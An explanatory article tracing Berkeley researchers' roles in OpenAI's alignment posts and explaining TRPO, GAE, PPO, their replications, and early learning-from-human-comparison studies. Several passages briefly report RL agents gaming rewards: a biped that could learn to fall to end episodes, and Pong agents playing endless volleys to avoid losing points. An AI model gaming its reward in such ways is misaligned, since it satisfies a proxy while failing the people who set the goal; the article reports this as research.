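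Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. He later became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. His MATS profile now lists him as executive director of the Alignment Research Center and a technical advisor to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the institute's successor.

### Who held the alignment posts

Several people have held OpenAI posts with "alignment" in the title or job description, and those posts differed a great deal. Whether Berkeley lab graduates led OpenAI's alignment work depends on which posts one counts.

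Schulman has the best case. His biography at Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) credits him with co-leading the post-training team from 2022 to 2024. Post-training is everything developers do to a language model after it has learned to predict text, including RLHF. The biography switches between "he" and "I", so the description of his role is evidently his own. It fits what others have reported about him, and the team's work was visible because it developed the models for ChatGPT and for OpenAI's paying developers.

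If alignment means getting a deployed model to act as people want, Schulman was one of the people in charge of it at OpenAI for about two years. But post-training also turns a text predictor into a product that is better at following instructions and writing code, so a company with no concern for safety would still need it. During those years, OpenAI also had separate alignment research teams led by other people.

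The most prominent of these was Superalignment, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Sutskever and Jan Leike headed it. Sutskever had trained at the University of Toronto. Leike, OpenAI's best-known head of alignment, had a background in reinforcement learning, but he did not acquire it at Berkeley. He wrote his doctoral thesis on the theory of reinforcement learning at the Australian National University and then worked at DeepMind.

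The Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Sutskever announced on May 14, 2024, that he was leaving (Metz, 2024, *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). Leike left within hours (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues as another of Sam Altman’s chiefs follows Ilya*), and OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Schulman then took over part of its responsibilities. On May 28, OpenAI announced a new safety committee of its board and listed him as a member, with the title head of alignment science.

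This is the only time a graduate of the Berkeley labs clearly held the senior research post in alignment, and it lasted about ten weeks. In early August, Schulman announced that he was leaving for Anthropic, a rival company founded by former OpenAI staff. ARY News carried his statement that he would do research there with people deeply engaged in the topics that interested him most. OpenAI's safety staff had already shrunk. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 remained of about 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. He put this down to "people sort of individually giving up". Because Schulman had only ten weeks and a reduced team, his title is weak evidence of what he achieved in the post.

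Achiam's title has caused more confusion. Sam Altman announced on September 25, 2024 that Achiam would lead a new team called Mission Alignment, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The name referred to keeping the company in line with its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, and the team's reported work did not involve training models. OpenAI called the team a support function that helped employees and the public understand the mission. Data Phoenix gave a similar account but added that the team also checked whether the company's internal operations were consistent with the mission.

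Even close followers of the field misread Achiam's title. *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* opens with an apology for mistaking Achiam for the head of "alignment", which its writer considers an important but very different job. News reports made the same mistake when OpenAI disbanded the team in early 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, wrote that the team had existed to keep the company's models safe and in line with human values, and treated it as the second core safety unit OpenAI had closed, after Superalignment. 吕 wrote that Achiam lost the right to review new products before their release.

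OpenAI's description may understate the team's importance, since a company closing a safety team has a reason to do so. But a right to hold back products would be an unusual power for a team of seven whose work was mainly communication, and neither OpenAI nor Data Phoenix described such a power. It is safer to conclude that Achiam worked on safety for years as a researcher, and that the post with "alignment" in its title was a different kind of job.

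Achiam became chief futurist in February 2026, to study how AI would change the world. On July 8, Beijing time, he announced he would leave at the end of the month, after almost nine years. 吕 reported that Achiam gave no specific reason and said he had considered the move for a long time. Achiam also said that people could now pursue the mission outside a leading AI company, because the whole world knew what AI might become.

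Several other people with safety posts left that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed Achiam's exit with those of Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. In July, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, already the head of alignment, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Glaese had come from DeepMind, a competitor, where she had worked on Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human feedback.

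### Where the Berkeley group went next

Most of the Berkeley researchers who joined OpenAI in 2016 had left before it trained its first language model on human feedback. In 2017 Abbeel, Chen and Duan founded a robotics company, Embodied Intelligence, with Tianhao Zhang, another member of Abbeel's lab. They later renamed it Covariant. Abbeel was its president and chief scientist, according to DeepAI's *Pieter Abbeel*. The company built software that let robot arms in warehouses pick up objects they had not handled before, which was close to what the lab had been attempting since its towel-folding work.

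Their departure matters for the claim of influence because three of the most senior or longest-serving people from the lab chose to build robots rather than stay at OpenAI. They may have left code and habits with their colleagues, but staff records would not include that. In August 2024 Amazon hired all three, along with about a quarter of Covariant's employees, and licensed the company's models. In December 2025 it put Abbeel in charge of its research on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. He therefore now works on language models, nearly a decade after his leave at OpenAI. Levine kept his Berkeley professorship and continued to work on robots. In 2024 he cofounded Physical Intelligence, which trains general-purpose models to control them.

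Schulman was the exception, since he stayed at OpenAI for almost nine years and moved from games and simulated robots to language models in that time. He then spent only about six months at Anthropic. In February 2025 he joined Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, and became its chief scientist. His Stanford biography still lists him at Anthropic, working on aligning language models and interested in written specifications of how a model should behave.

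## How the policy-gradient methods TRPO, GAE and PPO work

Schulman, Levine, Moritz, Michael Jordan and Abbeel, all at Berkeley, published TRPO in February 2015 and generalized advantage estimation (GAE), a way of estimating how good an action was, that June. Schulman was the only one of the five to co-write PPO, which came out of OpenAI in July 2017. Both TRPO and PPO can use GAE's advantage estimates.

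### The surrogate objective

After running one policy for a batch of episodes, a researcher would like to know how well a different policy would do without having to run it. Write $\eta(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$, where a reward that arrives $t$ steps into the episode counts only $\gamma^t$ times its face value. The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Sham Kakade and John Langford showed in 2002 that the gap in return between a new policy $\tilde\pi$ and the old one equals the advantages that the new policy collects on its way:

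$$\eta(\tilde\pi) - \eta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\left[\sum_{t \geq 0} \gamma^t A_\pi(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The old policy's advantage for an action is, on average, the action's reward plus the discounted value of the next situation, minus the value of the present one. In the discounted sum of these advantages over an episode, the values in the middle cancel, leaving the new policy's return minus the old policy's value at the start.

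The same sum can run over situations instead of time steps. If $\rho_{\tilde\pi}(s)$ stands for how often the new policy visits situation $s$, with later visits discounted, then

$$\eta(\tilde\pi) = \eta(\pi) + \sum_s \rho_{\tilde\pi}(s)\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \tilde\pi}\left[A_\pi(s,a)\right]$$

The average at the end runs over the actions that the new policy would choose in that situation. Only $\rho_{\tilde\pi}$ is out of reach, because nobody has run the new policy yet. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, followed Kakade and Langford in using the old policy's visits instead:

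$$L_\pi(\tilde\pi) = \eta(\pi) + \sum_s \rho_\pi(s)\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \tilde\pi}\left[A_\pi(s,a)\right]$$

At the old policy, this surrogate objective has the same value and slope as the true return, so it is reliable for very small policy changes.

A longer version of the bottle-cap task shows how the surrogate fails for large updates. Suppose the cap needs two clockwise turns in a row and the robot earns its point only if it gets both right. An untrained policy gets each turn right half the time, so its expected return is 0.25, ignoring discounting. Suppose an update then raises the chance of a correct first turn to 90 percent but lowers the chance of a correct second turn to 10 percent. The true return falls to 0.09, but the surrogate still predicts 0.25 because it uses the old policy's 50 percent chance of reaching a useful second turn. If the update had changed the chances only to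 60 and 40 percent, the surrogate would again have predicted 0.25, and the true return would have been 0.24. That change is a quarter as large, and its error of 0.01 is a sixteenth of the earlier 0.16.

### From a lower bound to a trust region

Kakade and Langford had already put a limit on this error, but only for mixtures, in which the agent follows some new policy with probability $\alpha$ and the old one otherwise. Mixtures are awkward with neural networks, since a blend of two networks is not itself a network of the same kind. Schulman and colleagues proved a similar limit for any two policies. They measured the distance between policies by KL divergence, which for two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ is

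$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero when the distributions are the same. Moving from an even choice between two actions to a 60–40 choice gives a KL divergence of about 0.02, and moving to 90–10 gives about 0.51. The theorem is

$$\eta(\tilde\pi) \geq L_\pi(\tilde\pi) - C\, D_{KL}^{\max}(\pi, \tilde\pi), \qquad C = \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the size of the largest advantage of any action, positive or negative, and $D_{KL}^{\max}$ is the KL divergence in the situation where the two policies differ most.

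In one of the paper's two proofs, both policies run on the same stream of random numbers, so they usually choose the same action. The surrogate correctly accounts for the first time they disagree, and its error comes entirely from episodes in which they disagree at least twice. If one disagreement has a small probability $\alpha$, two have a probability of order $\alpha^2$, as in the bottle-cap example. The KL divergence appears in the error bound because $\alpha^2$ never exceeds it when the random numbers are matched as well as possible.

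In theory, this bound gives an algorithm that can never make the policy worse. At the old policy the KL term is zero, so the right side equals the old return. The algorithm picks the policy that maximizes the right side. That maximum is at least the old return, and the new policy's true return is at least that maximum.

In practice the guarantee is too expensive. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the value in the paper's robot experiments, $C$ is 39,600 times $\epsilon$, and a penalty of that size would hardly let the policy move. Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a hard limit $\delta$, applied the limit to the average situation instead of the worst one, and estimated both quantities from sampled actions:

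$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\theta_{old}}(a \mid s)}\, \hat A(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_s\left[D_{KL}\big(\pi_{\theta_{old}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right] \leq \delta$$

The fraction, called the probability ratio, reweights each action the old policy chose by how much more or less often the new policy would choose it. The limit defines the "trust region" of the title. With the paper's setting of $\delta = 0.01$, a policy that chooses evenly between two actions can shift to about 57–43 in one update.

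The proof doesn't cover this practical version of TRPO, and it assumes exact advantages, which no real system has. Schulman and colleagues say only that TRPO "tends to give monotonic improvement", which is a claim about their experiments.

### How TRPO finds its step, and whose idea that was

To solve the constrained problem, TRPO approximates the objective as linear and the KL limit as quadratic. The best direction is then $F^{-1}g$, where $g$ is the ordinary policy gradient and $F$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly a change in the parameters alters the policy's action probabilities. Multiplying by $F^{-1}$ lets parameters that barely affect behavior change much more than sensitive ones.

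Even for the paper's Atari network, with 33,500 parameters, $F$ would have more than a billion entries. TRPO uses the conjugate gradient method instead of building the matrix. This method finds an approximate answer from about ten multiplications by $F$, which TRPO computes on a tenth of the data. TRPO then makes the step as long as the KL limit allows, and shortens it if the surrogate doesn't improve or the step turns out to exceed the limit. Without this check, the algorithm occasionally took steps that ruined the policy.

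The direction $F^{-1}g$ is the natural policy gradient, which Kakade had published more than a decade earlier. His method used a fixed step size, whereas TRPO computes a new one from the KL limit at every update. Schulman and colleagues also cite KL-limited updates by Bagnell and Schneider in 2003 and by Jan Peters and coauthors in 2008 and 2010. Levine and Abbeel's guided policy search also used a KL limit, but to keep the robot where its learned model of the physics was still accurate.

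Kakade and Langford published the basic idea of cautious policy updates six years before Abbeel's lab at Berkeley existed. The lab contributed the proof for general policies and a procedure that worked on neural networks with tens of thousands of parameters.

### TRPO's first experiments

The researchers tested TRPO on a swimmer, a hopper and a walker, all two-dimensional robots simulated in MuJoCo. Each robot was rewarded for forward speed, with a small penalty for effort. The hopper and the walker also received a bonus for staying up, and the walker was penalized for hard footfalls. Training lasted 200 updates, with 50,000 simulated steps per update for the swimmer and a million for the others. The policies were general-purpose networks of 364 to 8,206 parameters, with no built-in rules for balance or stepping.

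TRPO came in two versions. The "single path" version learned from ordinary episodes. The "vine" version returned the simulator to situations it had already visited and tried several actions from each. This gives better advantage estimates but is rarely possible outside a simulator. Over five runs per method, both versions solved every task and found the best solutions. Two methods that search for parameters without gradients did poorly on the larger problems.

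The most informative comparison was with the natural policy gradient, which differs from single-path TRPO only in how it sets the step size. The natural gradient did well on the swimmer and on balancing a pole on a cart, but it never learned to hop or walk forward, even with the best of a range of step sizes the researchers tried. This is good evidence that the KL limit itself helps. The researchers could test the stricter worst-case limit only on the cart-pole task, where learning was somewhat slower but otherwise similar.

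Results on seven Atari games were mixed. The single-path version outscored DeepMind's 2013 program on four of them, including Enduro (534.6 to 470) and Q\*bert (1,973.5 to 1,952), but scored far lower on Breakout (10.8 to 168). The researchers ran TRPO only once per game and warned that scores varied a lot between runs. They argued that the method was general, because it could learn both to walk and to play from screen images even though they had not designed it for games.

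### GAE and the price of a less noisy estimate

TRPO needs an estimate of each action's advantage. One estimate is the return minus the value baseline, but it is noisy because it also depends on every later action and random event in the episode. An alternative is to use the actual reward for only one step and estimate the rest with a second network trained to predict values. This is much less noisy, but errors in the value network bias the estimate.

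Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, blend the two. They first define the one-step error

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

which measures how much better things look after one step than the value network expected. (This $\delta_t$ has nothing to do with TRPO's limit $\delta$.) The GAE estimate adds up the present and later errors with shrinking weights:

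$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The parameter $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1. At 0, the formula uses only the one-step error. At 1, the intermediate value estimates cancel, leaving the whole discounted return minus the estimated value of the starting state.

For example, an episode might have three steps with rewards 0, 0 and 1, and the value network might give the three situations values of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6. Without discounting, the one-step errors are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4. The estimated advantage of the first action is 0.2 at $\lambda = 0$, 0.25 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 0.5 at $\lambda = 1$. The estimate at $\lambda = 1$ is right on average even if the value network is poor, but it credits the first action for luck on the third step. The estimate at $\lambda = 0$ excludes that luck but depends entirely on whether 0.7 and 0.5 are good estimates.

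So $\lambda$ trades bias against noise. More data averages out noise but not bias, so bias can leave the algorithm stuck on a bad policy. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the settings PPO later used for simulated robots, an action gets credit mainly for what happens in the next 17 steps or so.

Schulman and colleagues credit the formula to Kimura and Kobayashi in 1998 and Wawrzyński in 2009. They contributed the analysis and showed that the estimator worked with large networks and TRPO's updates. On the cart-pole task, averaged over 21 runs, the policy improved fastest with $\lambda$ between 0.92 and 0.98. A simulated three-dimensional biped with ten powered joints learned a fast, stable run best with $\lambda$ between 0.96 and 0.99. Training took 1,000 updates of 50,000 steps each, equivalent to 5.8 days of practice, and about two hours of computing. For a four-legged robot, a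 $\lambda$ of 0.96 worked better than 0. For getting up from the floor, 0.96 and 1 worked about equally well.

The researchers wrote all these rewards by hand, and neither Berkeley paper discusses learning a reward from people. The biped's walking reward included a constant 0.2 points per step, because otherwise the penalties for effort and impact could have taught it to fall to end each episode as quickly as possible. Both papers acknowledge funding from the US Navy, the Army and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA.

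### rllab and Gym, software shared by Berkeley and OpenAI

Comparing such methods requires common tasks and code. In April 2016, Duan, Chen, Houthooft, Schulman and Abbeel published a benchmark for continuous control, which covers tasks like walking, where actions are forces rather than button presses. They released the tasks and reference versions of the main algorithms as rllab. All five had ties to Abbeel's lab and worked at OpenAI at some point that year, so it makes little sense to credit rllab to one institution.

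OpenAI Gym, released the same month, was more clearly the company's own work. Only two of its paper's seven authors, Schulman and Tang, came from the Berkeley lab. Gym gave simulated robots, Atari games and other tasks a common interface, so that the same program could train on any of them.

The PPO paper's robot experiments use Gym tasks, and its policy network follows designs from the TRPO paper and the rllab benchmark, both from Berkeley. A footnote on one of the competing methods refers readers to homework code from Berkeley's deep RL course. The acknowledgements thank Duan and Chen.

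### PPO's clipped objective

TRPO had drawbacks for everyday use. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, call it relatively complicated. They also say that it doesn't work with networks that contain deliberate noise, or with a single network that serves as both policy and value estimator. They wanted TRPO's reliability from ordinary gradient steps, the kind that deep learning software already performs. Their solution was to build the caution into the objective. With $r_t(\theta)$ now standing for the probability ratio, and not for a reward, the clipped objective is

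$$L^{CLIP}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(r_t(\theta)\,\hat A_t,\ \bar r_t(\theta)\,\hat A_t\right)\right]$$

Here $\bar r_t(\theta)$ is the clipped ratio. It equals the ordinary ratio when that ratio is between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and otherwise equals the nearer of those two limits. The setting $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2 and is unrelated to the $\epsilon$ in TRPO's bound.

Suppose the old policy chose an action with probability 0.2 and the new one chooses it with probability 0.3, so the ratio is 1.5. If the action's advantage is +1, the unclipped term is 1.5 and the clipped term is 1.2, and the objective uses the smaller, 1.2. If the advantage is −1, the terms are −1.5 and −1.2, and the objective uses −1.5. The table also shows the cases in which the probability has fallen to 0.1.

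| New probability | Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped | Clipped | Counted | Effect of further training on this action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | +1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Lowers its probability |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Raises its probability |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |

Clipping therefore removes the incentive to change an action's probability only when that probability has already moved far in the direction that raises the objective. A good action adds no more to the objective at 1.5 times its old probability than at 1.2 times, so raising it further on the same batch brings no benefit.

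When a bad action has become more likely, the policy has moved the wrong way. This happens easily because one network sets the probabilities for every situation, so a change that helps in one can do damage in another. If the objective used the clipped value of −1.2 here, it would be flat, and training could not correct the mistake. With the full −1.5, training still pushes the probability back down.

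PPO's limit also applies to individual actions, while TRPO's applies to an average. Trivedi, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust Regions Sell, But Who's Buying?* that this difference matters for rare actions. If an action's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100, yet the KL divergence in that situation can be as low as 0.0095, just inside TRPO's usual limit. PPO would stop rewarding the increase at a ratio of 1.2.

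Taking the minimum makes the clipped objective a lower bound on the surrogate but not on the true return, and the paper proves no counterpart to TRPO's theorem. Clipping removes the incentive for large policy changes but does not prevent them.

Each round of PPO starts by running the policy to collect data, for 2,048 steps in the robot experiments. The algorithm then computes advantages with GAE and goes through the data ten times in batches of 64, taking a gradient step on each batch. That makes 320 gradient steps on the same data, which is the kind of reuse OpenAI's tutorial warns against with the plain policy gradient. The Atari version adds two terms to the objective, one to train the value estimates and one to reward the policy for keeping its choices varied.

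The PPO paper also tests a KL penalty as an alternative closer to TRPO's theory. The penalty's weight doubles when the policy has moved too far and halves when it has barely moved. Language model developers later used a KL penalty for a different purpose, to keep the model close to its starting point.

### PPO's first results

Schulman and colleagues compared these versions on seven simulated robots from Gym, with three runs of a million steps on each. They rescaled each robot's scores so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result became 1.

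| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| No limit on the update | −0.39 |
| Clipping with $\epsilon$ at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82 and 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty (three settings) | 0.68 to 0.74 |
| Fixed KL penalty (four settings) | 0.62 to 0.72 |

The negative score comes largely from one robot, the half cheetah, on which the version without clipping or a penalty ended up far worse than random. Using either one clearly helped a lot. The evidence that clipping works better than a penalty is weaker, because the gap between 0.82 and 0.74 is based on 21 runs per version and the paper gives no margins of error.

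The researchers then compared PPO with TRPO and four other methods on the same robots, and PPO did better than the others on almost every one. To show how PPO performed on harder problems, they trained a three-dimensional humanoid to run, steer toward a moving target, and get up while being pelted with cubes.

"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compared PPO with A2C and ACER, but not TRPO, on 49 Atari games, with three runs per game. By average score over the whole of training, which favors fast learners, PPO won 30 games, ACER 18 and A2C one. By average score over the last 100 episodes, ACER won 28, PPO 19 and A2C one, with one tie. So PPO learned faster, but ACER more often finished ahead. The paper's main argument for PPO over ACER was that PPO is much simpler.

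### How much of the gain came from the code

OpenAI released PPO's code in Baselines, its public collection of RL implementations. Baselines lists ten authors, including Schulman and three of his four PPO coauthors. Schulman is the only one of the ten whom staff records connect to Abbeel's lab.

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found nine details in PPO's code that the PPO paper barely mentioned. For example, the code rescaled rewards by a running measure of their spread, normalized the robot's observations, initialized the network's weights in a particular way, and reduced the step size during training. Almost all of these details could be added to TRPO just as easily.

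The researchers, at MIT and the investment firm Two Sigma, trained both methods with and without the details, using at least 80 agents for each average.

| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with code details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with code details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

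Engstrom and colleagues conclude that implementation details account for most of PPO's gain over TRPO. The share depends on the task and on how one counts. On Hopper, standard PPO, which includes these details, beats TRPO without them by 470 points. PPO's lead is only 99 points when neither method has the details and 47 when both do, so the update rule explains between a tenth and a fifth of the gain. On Walker2d, the same calculation puts the update rule's share anywhere from zero to about half. On Humanoid, TRPO with the details beats PPO.

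The researchers also trained a version of PPO without clipping, which scored 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid. They write that it often matches standard PPO. That is fair for Humanoid and roughly fair for Hopper, but on Walker2d it scored about 13 percent lower. The comparison also favored the version without clipping, because the researchers searched for its best combination of code details, while standard PPO kept the ones from Baselines.

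This seems to contradict the −0.39 in the original paper. The settings in the appendix may explain the difference. The successful version without clipping used a policy step size five to eight times smaller than standard PPO's, while the 2017 experiment kept the same step size for every version. Clipping may mostly protect training from the effects of large steps, and careful tuning can replace at least some of it.

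Measurements of the policies during training on Humanoid support the same conclusion. PPO's largest probability ratios regularly went beyond the clipping range. Every ratio is exactly 1 at the start of each round, so the first gradient step is the same with or without clipping, and nothing in the objective limits how far that step goes. The average KL divergence still stayed small, but it changed differently over training depending on whether PPO used the code details, so those details affected how far the policy moved, which clipping was meant to control.

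If PPO's success owed much to unpublished tricks in Baselines, then part of the credit belongs to the mostly non-Berkeley team at OpenAI that put together the code and know-how, rather than to Berkeley. Schulman may have brought some of those tricks with him from Berkeley, but neither the papers nor the code's author list shows whether he did.

### Later replications

In the largest follow-up, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues at Google built one program with more than 50 adjustable choices and trained over 250,000 agents on five Gym robots. With every choice set as in Baselines, they got results similar to those in the PPO paper. They then varied the choices in groups.

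Their results were more favorable to PPO's objective, which did better than the alternatives on four of the five robots and was among the best on the fifth. Even when each alternative had its own best setting, PPO did best on the two hardest robots, Ant and Humanoid, which the original PPO experiments had not included. The plain policy gradient was among the worst methods on every task, and the researchers conclude that some limit on how far the policy moves is crucial for learning from little data. The alternatives did not include TRPO, so the study is stronger evidence for cautious updates in general than for PPO over TRPO.

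Andrychowicz and colleagues also confirm that small details affect performance. Shrinking the starting weights of the policy's last layer improved performance on Humanoid by 66 percent, though papers rarely mention this choice. Clipping the value network's updates, one of the nine details in Baselines, made results worse.

Even the official code gave different results over time. ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) traces its revisions. PPO scored 274.8 on Breakout in the original paper, about 114 in OpenAI's October 2018 benchmark, and about 409 with the final version of the code, from January 2020. Several widely used RL libraries later copied that version closely, but others still differ. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) traced a gap between otherwise strong versions of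 PPO to a single setting, the maximum number of frames in an episode.

Researchers still disagree about the value of clipping. In *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025), PPO trained image generators to render colors, shapes and textures as asked, and it reached higher and steadier rewards with clipping than without. But both versions used the same settings, so smaller steps might have closed the gap, as they may have done for the simulated robots. Trivedi and colleagues argue that clipping can also limit how much a policy improves. In nine long runs on Humanoid, standard PPO stopped improving early, while a variant that clips the square root of the ratio kept improving. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) describes clipping as widely used but poorly understood.

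## Experiments that trained models on human comparisons, 2017 to 2022

Schulman and his coauthors tested TRPO and PPO on tasks with a hand-written reward, such as a robot's forward speed or an Atari score. Many goals are hard to write as a reward, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A designer could write a simple reward based on the robot's sensors, but the robot might earn it without doing what anyone wanted. This was the first of four studies in which OpenAI researchers learned the reward from people's comparisons, and the other three used language models.

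### Forerunners outside Berkeley and OpenAI

Researchers elsewhere had been training agents on human judgments for years. In 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published TAMER, a framework in which an agent learns a reward function from the feedback of a person watching it. Knox wrote his 2012 doctoral thesis at the University of Texas at Austin on the same subject. In 2011 Patrick Pilarski and colleagues used reinforcement learning and human feedback to train the controller of a prosthesis.

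Others asked people only which of two behaviors was better. Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues published a formal framework for this approach, called preference-based RL, in 2012. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag collected preferences between whole attempts at a task and fitted a reward to them. Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli used comparisons between stretches of behavior.

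Christiano and colleagues describe their algorithm as the same basic approach as Akrour's, with a way of asking for feedback that closely follows Wilson's. They claim that the scale is new. Akrour's team had worked on small tasks, with at most four degrees of freedom, and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. Wilson's team had used simulated answers instead of real people. The 2017 study used neural networks for both the policy and the reward, on robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and on Atari games. Researchers have an incentive to play down their predecessors, so this acknowledgment of earlier work is credible. The idea of learning a reward from comparisons is therefore older than OpenAI, and deep RL made it work on harder tasks.

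### Robots and Atari games, 2017

In the 2017 method, three processes run at the same time. An RL algorithm trains the policy to earn a high predicted reward. A person compares pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behavior and picks the better clip, declares a tie or answers "can't tell". A reward model learns to predict these choices, and its predictions become the reward for the RL algorithm.

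The researchers made sure that the agents could learn the goal only from people's answers. They blacked out the score on the Atari screens. They also removed the rule that ends an episode when a robot falls over, because an agent could learn from the ending that falling is bad. They dropped the usual penalty for effort, since a person watching a video can't see the torques in a robot's joints.

Christiano and colleagues used TRPO for the robots and A2C, a policy-gradient method from DeepMind, for the games. They chose policy-gradient methods because these had already worked in other research where the reward changes while the policy learns, but they write that any RL algorithm suited to the task would do. They kept the standard settings except for TRPO's bonus for varied behavior, which they adjusted because TRPO relies on its trust region to keep the policy exploring, and that may not be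 enough when the reward is changing.

### How comparisons become a reward

The reward model gives each clip a score $r$, and the difference between two scores predicts which clip a person will choose:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If the two scores are equal, the model predicts that people will choose each clip 50 percent of the time. If the scores differ by 1, it predicts that they will choose the higher-scoring clip 73 percent of the time. The figure is 88 percent for a difference of 2 and 95 percent for a difference of 3. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this model in 1952. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins.

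Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Suppose A's score is 1 higher than B's. Each time a person picks A, training widens the gap in proportion to 0.27, the probability the model gave B, and each time a person picks B, training narrows the gap in proportion to 0.73, the probability it gave A. If people pick A in 73 of 100 comparisons, these changes cancel and the gap stays at 1.

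The gap therefore measures how consistently people choose A, not how much better they think it is. If everyone finds A slightly better, nearly all of them pick it and the gap grows large. If 73 percent strongly prefer A and the rest strongly prefer B, the gap is only 1. In the 2017 version, the researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, so the predicted probability never rises above 95 percent.

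Only differences between scores affect the reward model's predictions, so adding 10 points to every score would not change them. It could still disturb the RL stage, as it did in the bottle-cap example. All four studies therefore shift the scores to a fixed average, such as 0, before or during RL.

### What the first study found

Each robot task used 700 comparisons and each Atari game 5,500. Contractors took three to five seconds per answer, so a task needed between half an hour and five hours of a person's time. On all eight robot tasks, the comparisons were enough to nearly match the performance of RL with the true reward. On the four-legged Ant task, human feedback worked much better than simulated answers based on the true reward. The researchers had told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint.

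The Atari results were more uneven. On the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress toward passing another car, and the agent beat one trained on the real score. On Q\*bert, the agent never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with real people comes from a single run, and one of the researchers gave the feedback on two of the robot tasks, so small differences between tasks mean little.

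In the best-known result, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright each time, in under an hour and with 900 comparisons. Nobody had written a reward for a backflip, and it is unclear how anyone would, so there is no score to compare the result with. They also taught a half cheetah to run on one leg, with 800 comparisons, and an Enduro car to stay level with the traffic, with about 1,300.

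Christiano and colleagues found that the comparisons had to continue throughout training. When they collected all of them at the start, the reward model learned only part of the goal. On Pong, some agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless volleys. The researchers estimated that the comparisons for an Atari game cost about $36 in labor at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

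### GPT-2, 2019

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to text. Their policy was the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year. People picked the best of four possible continuations of a passage, which requires only a small extension of the comparison model. The team trained the policy with the RL algorithm PPO, using the code from Baselines with most settings at their defaults.

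In the two simplest tasks, GPT-2 continued passages from novels in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. After the model was trained on 5,000 human choices, people preferred its cheerful continuations to the original model's 88 percent of the time, and its descriptive ones 86 percent of the time. They also preferred its cheerful continuations 77 percent of the time to those of a model trained on the output of a program that classifies product reviews as positive or negative. This is good evidence that collecting human judgments was worthwhile even for a quality as simple as cheerfulness.

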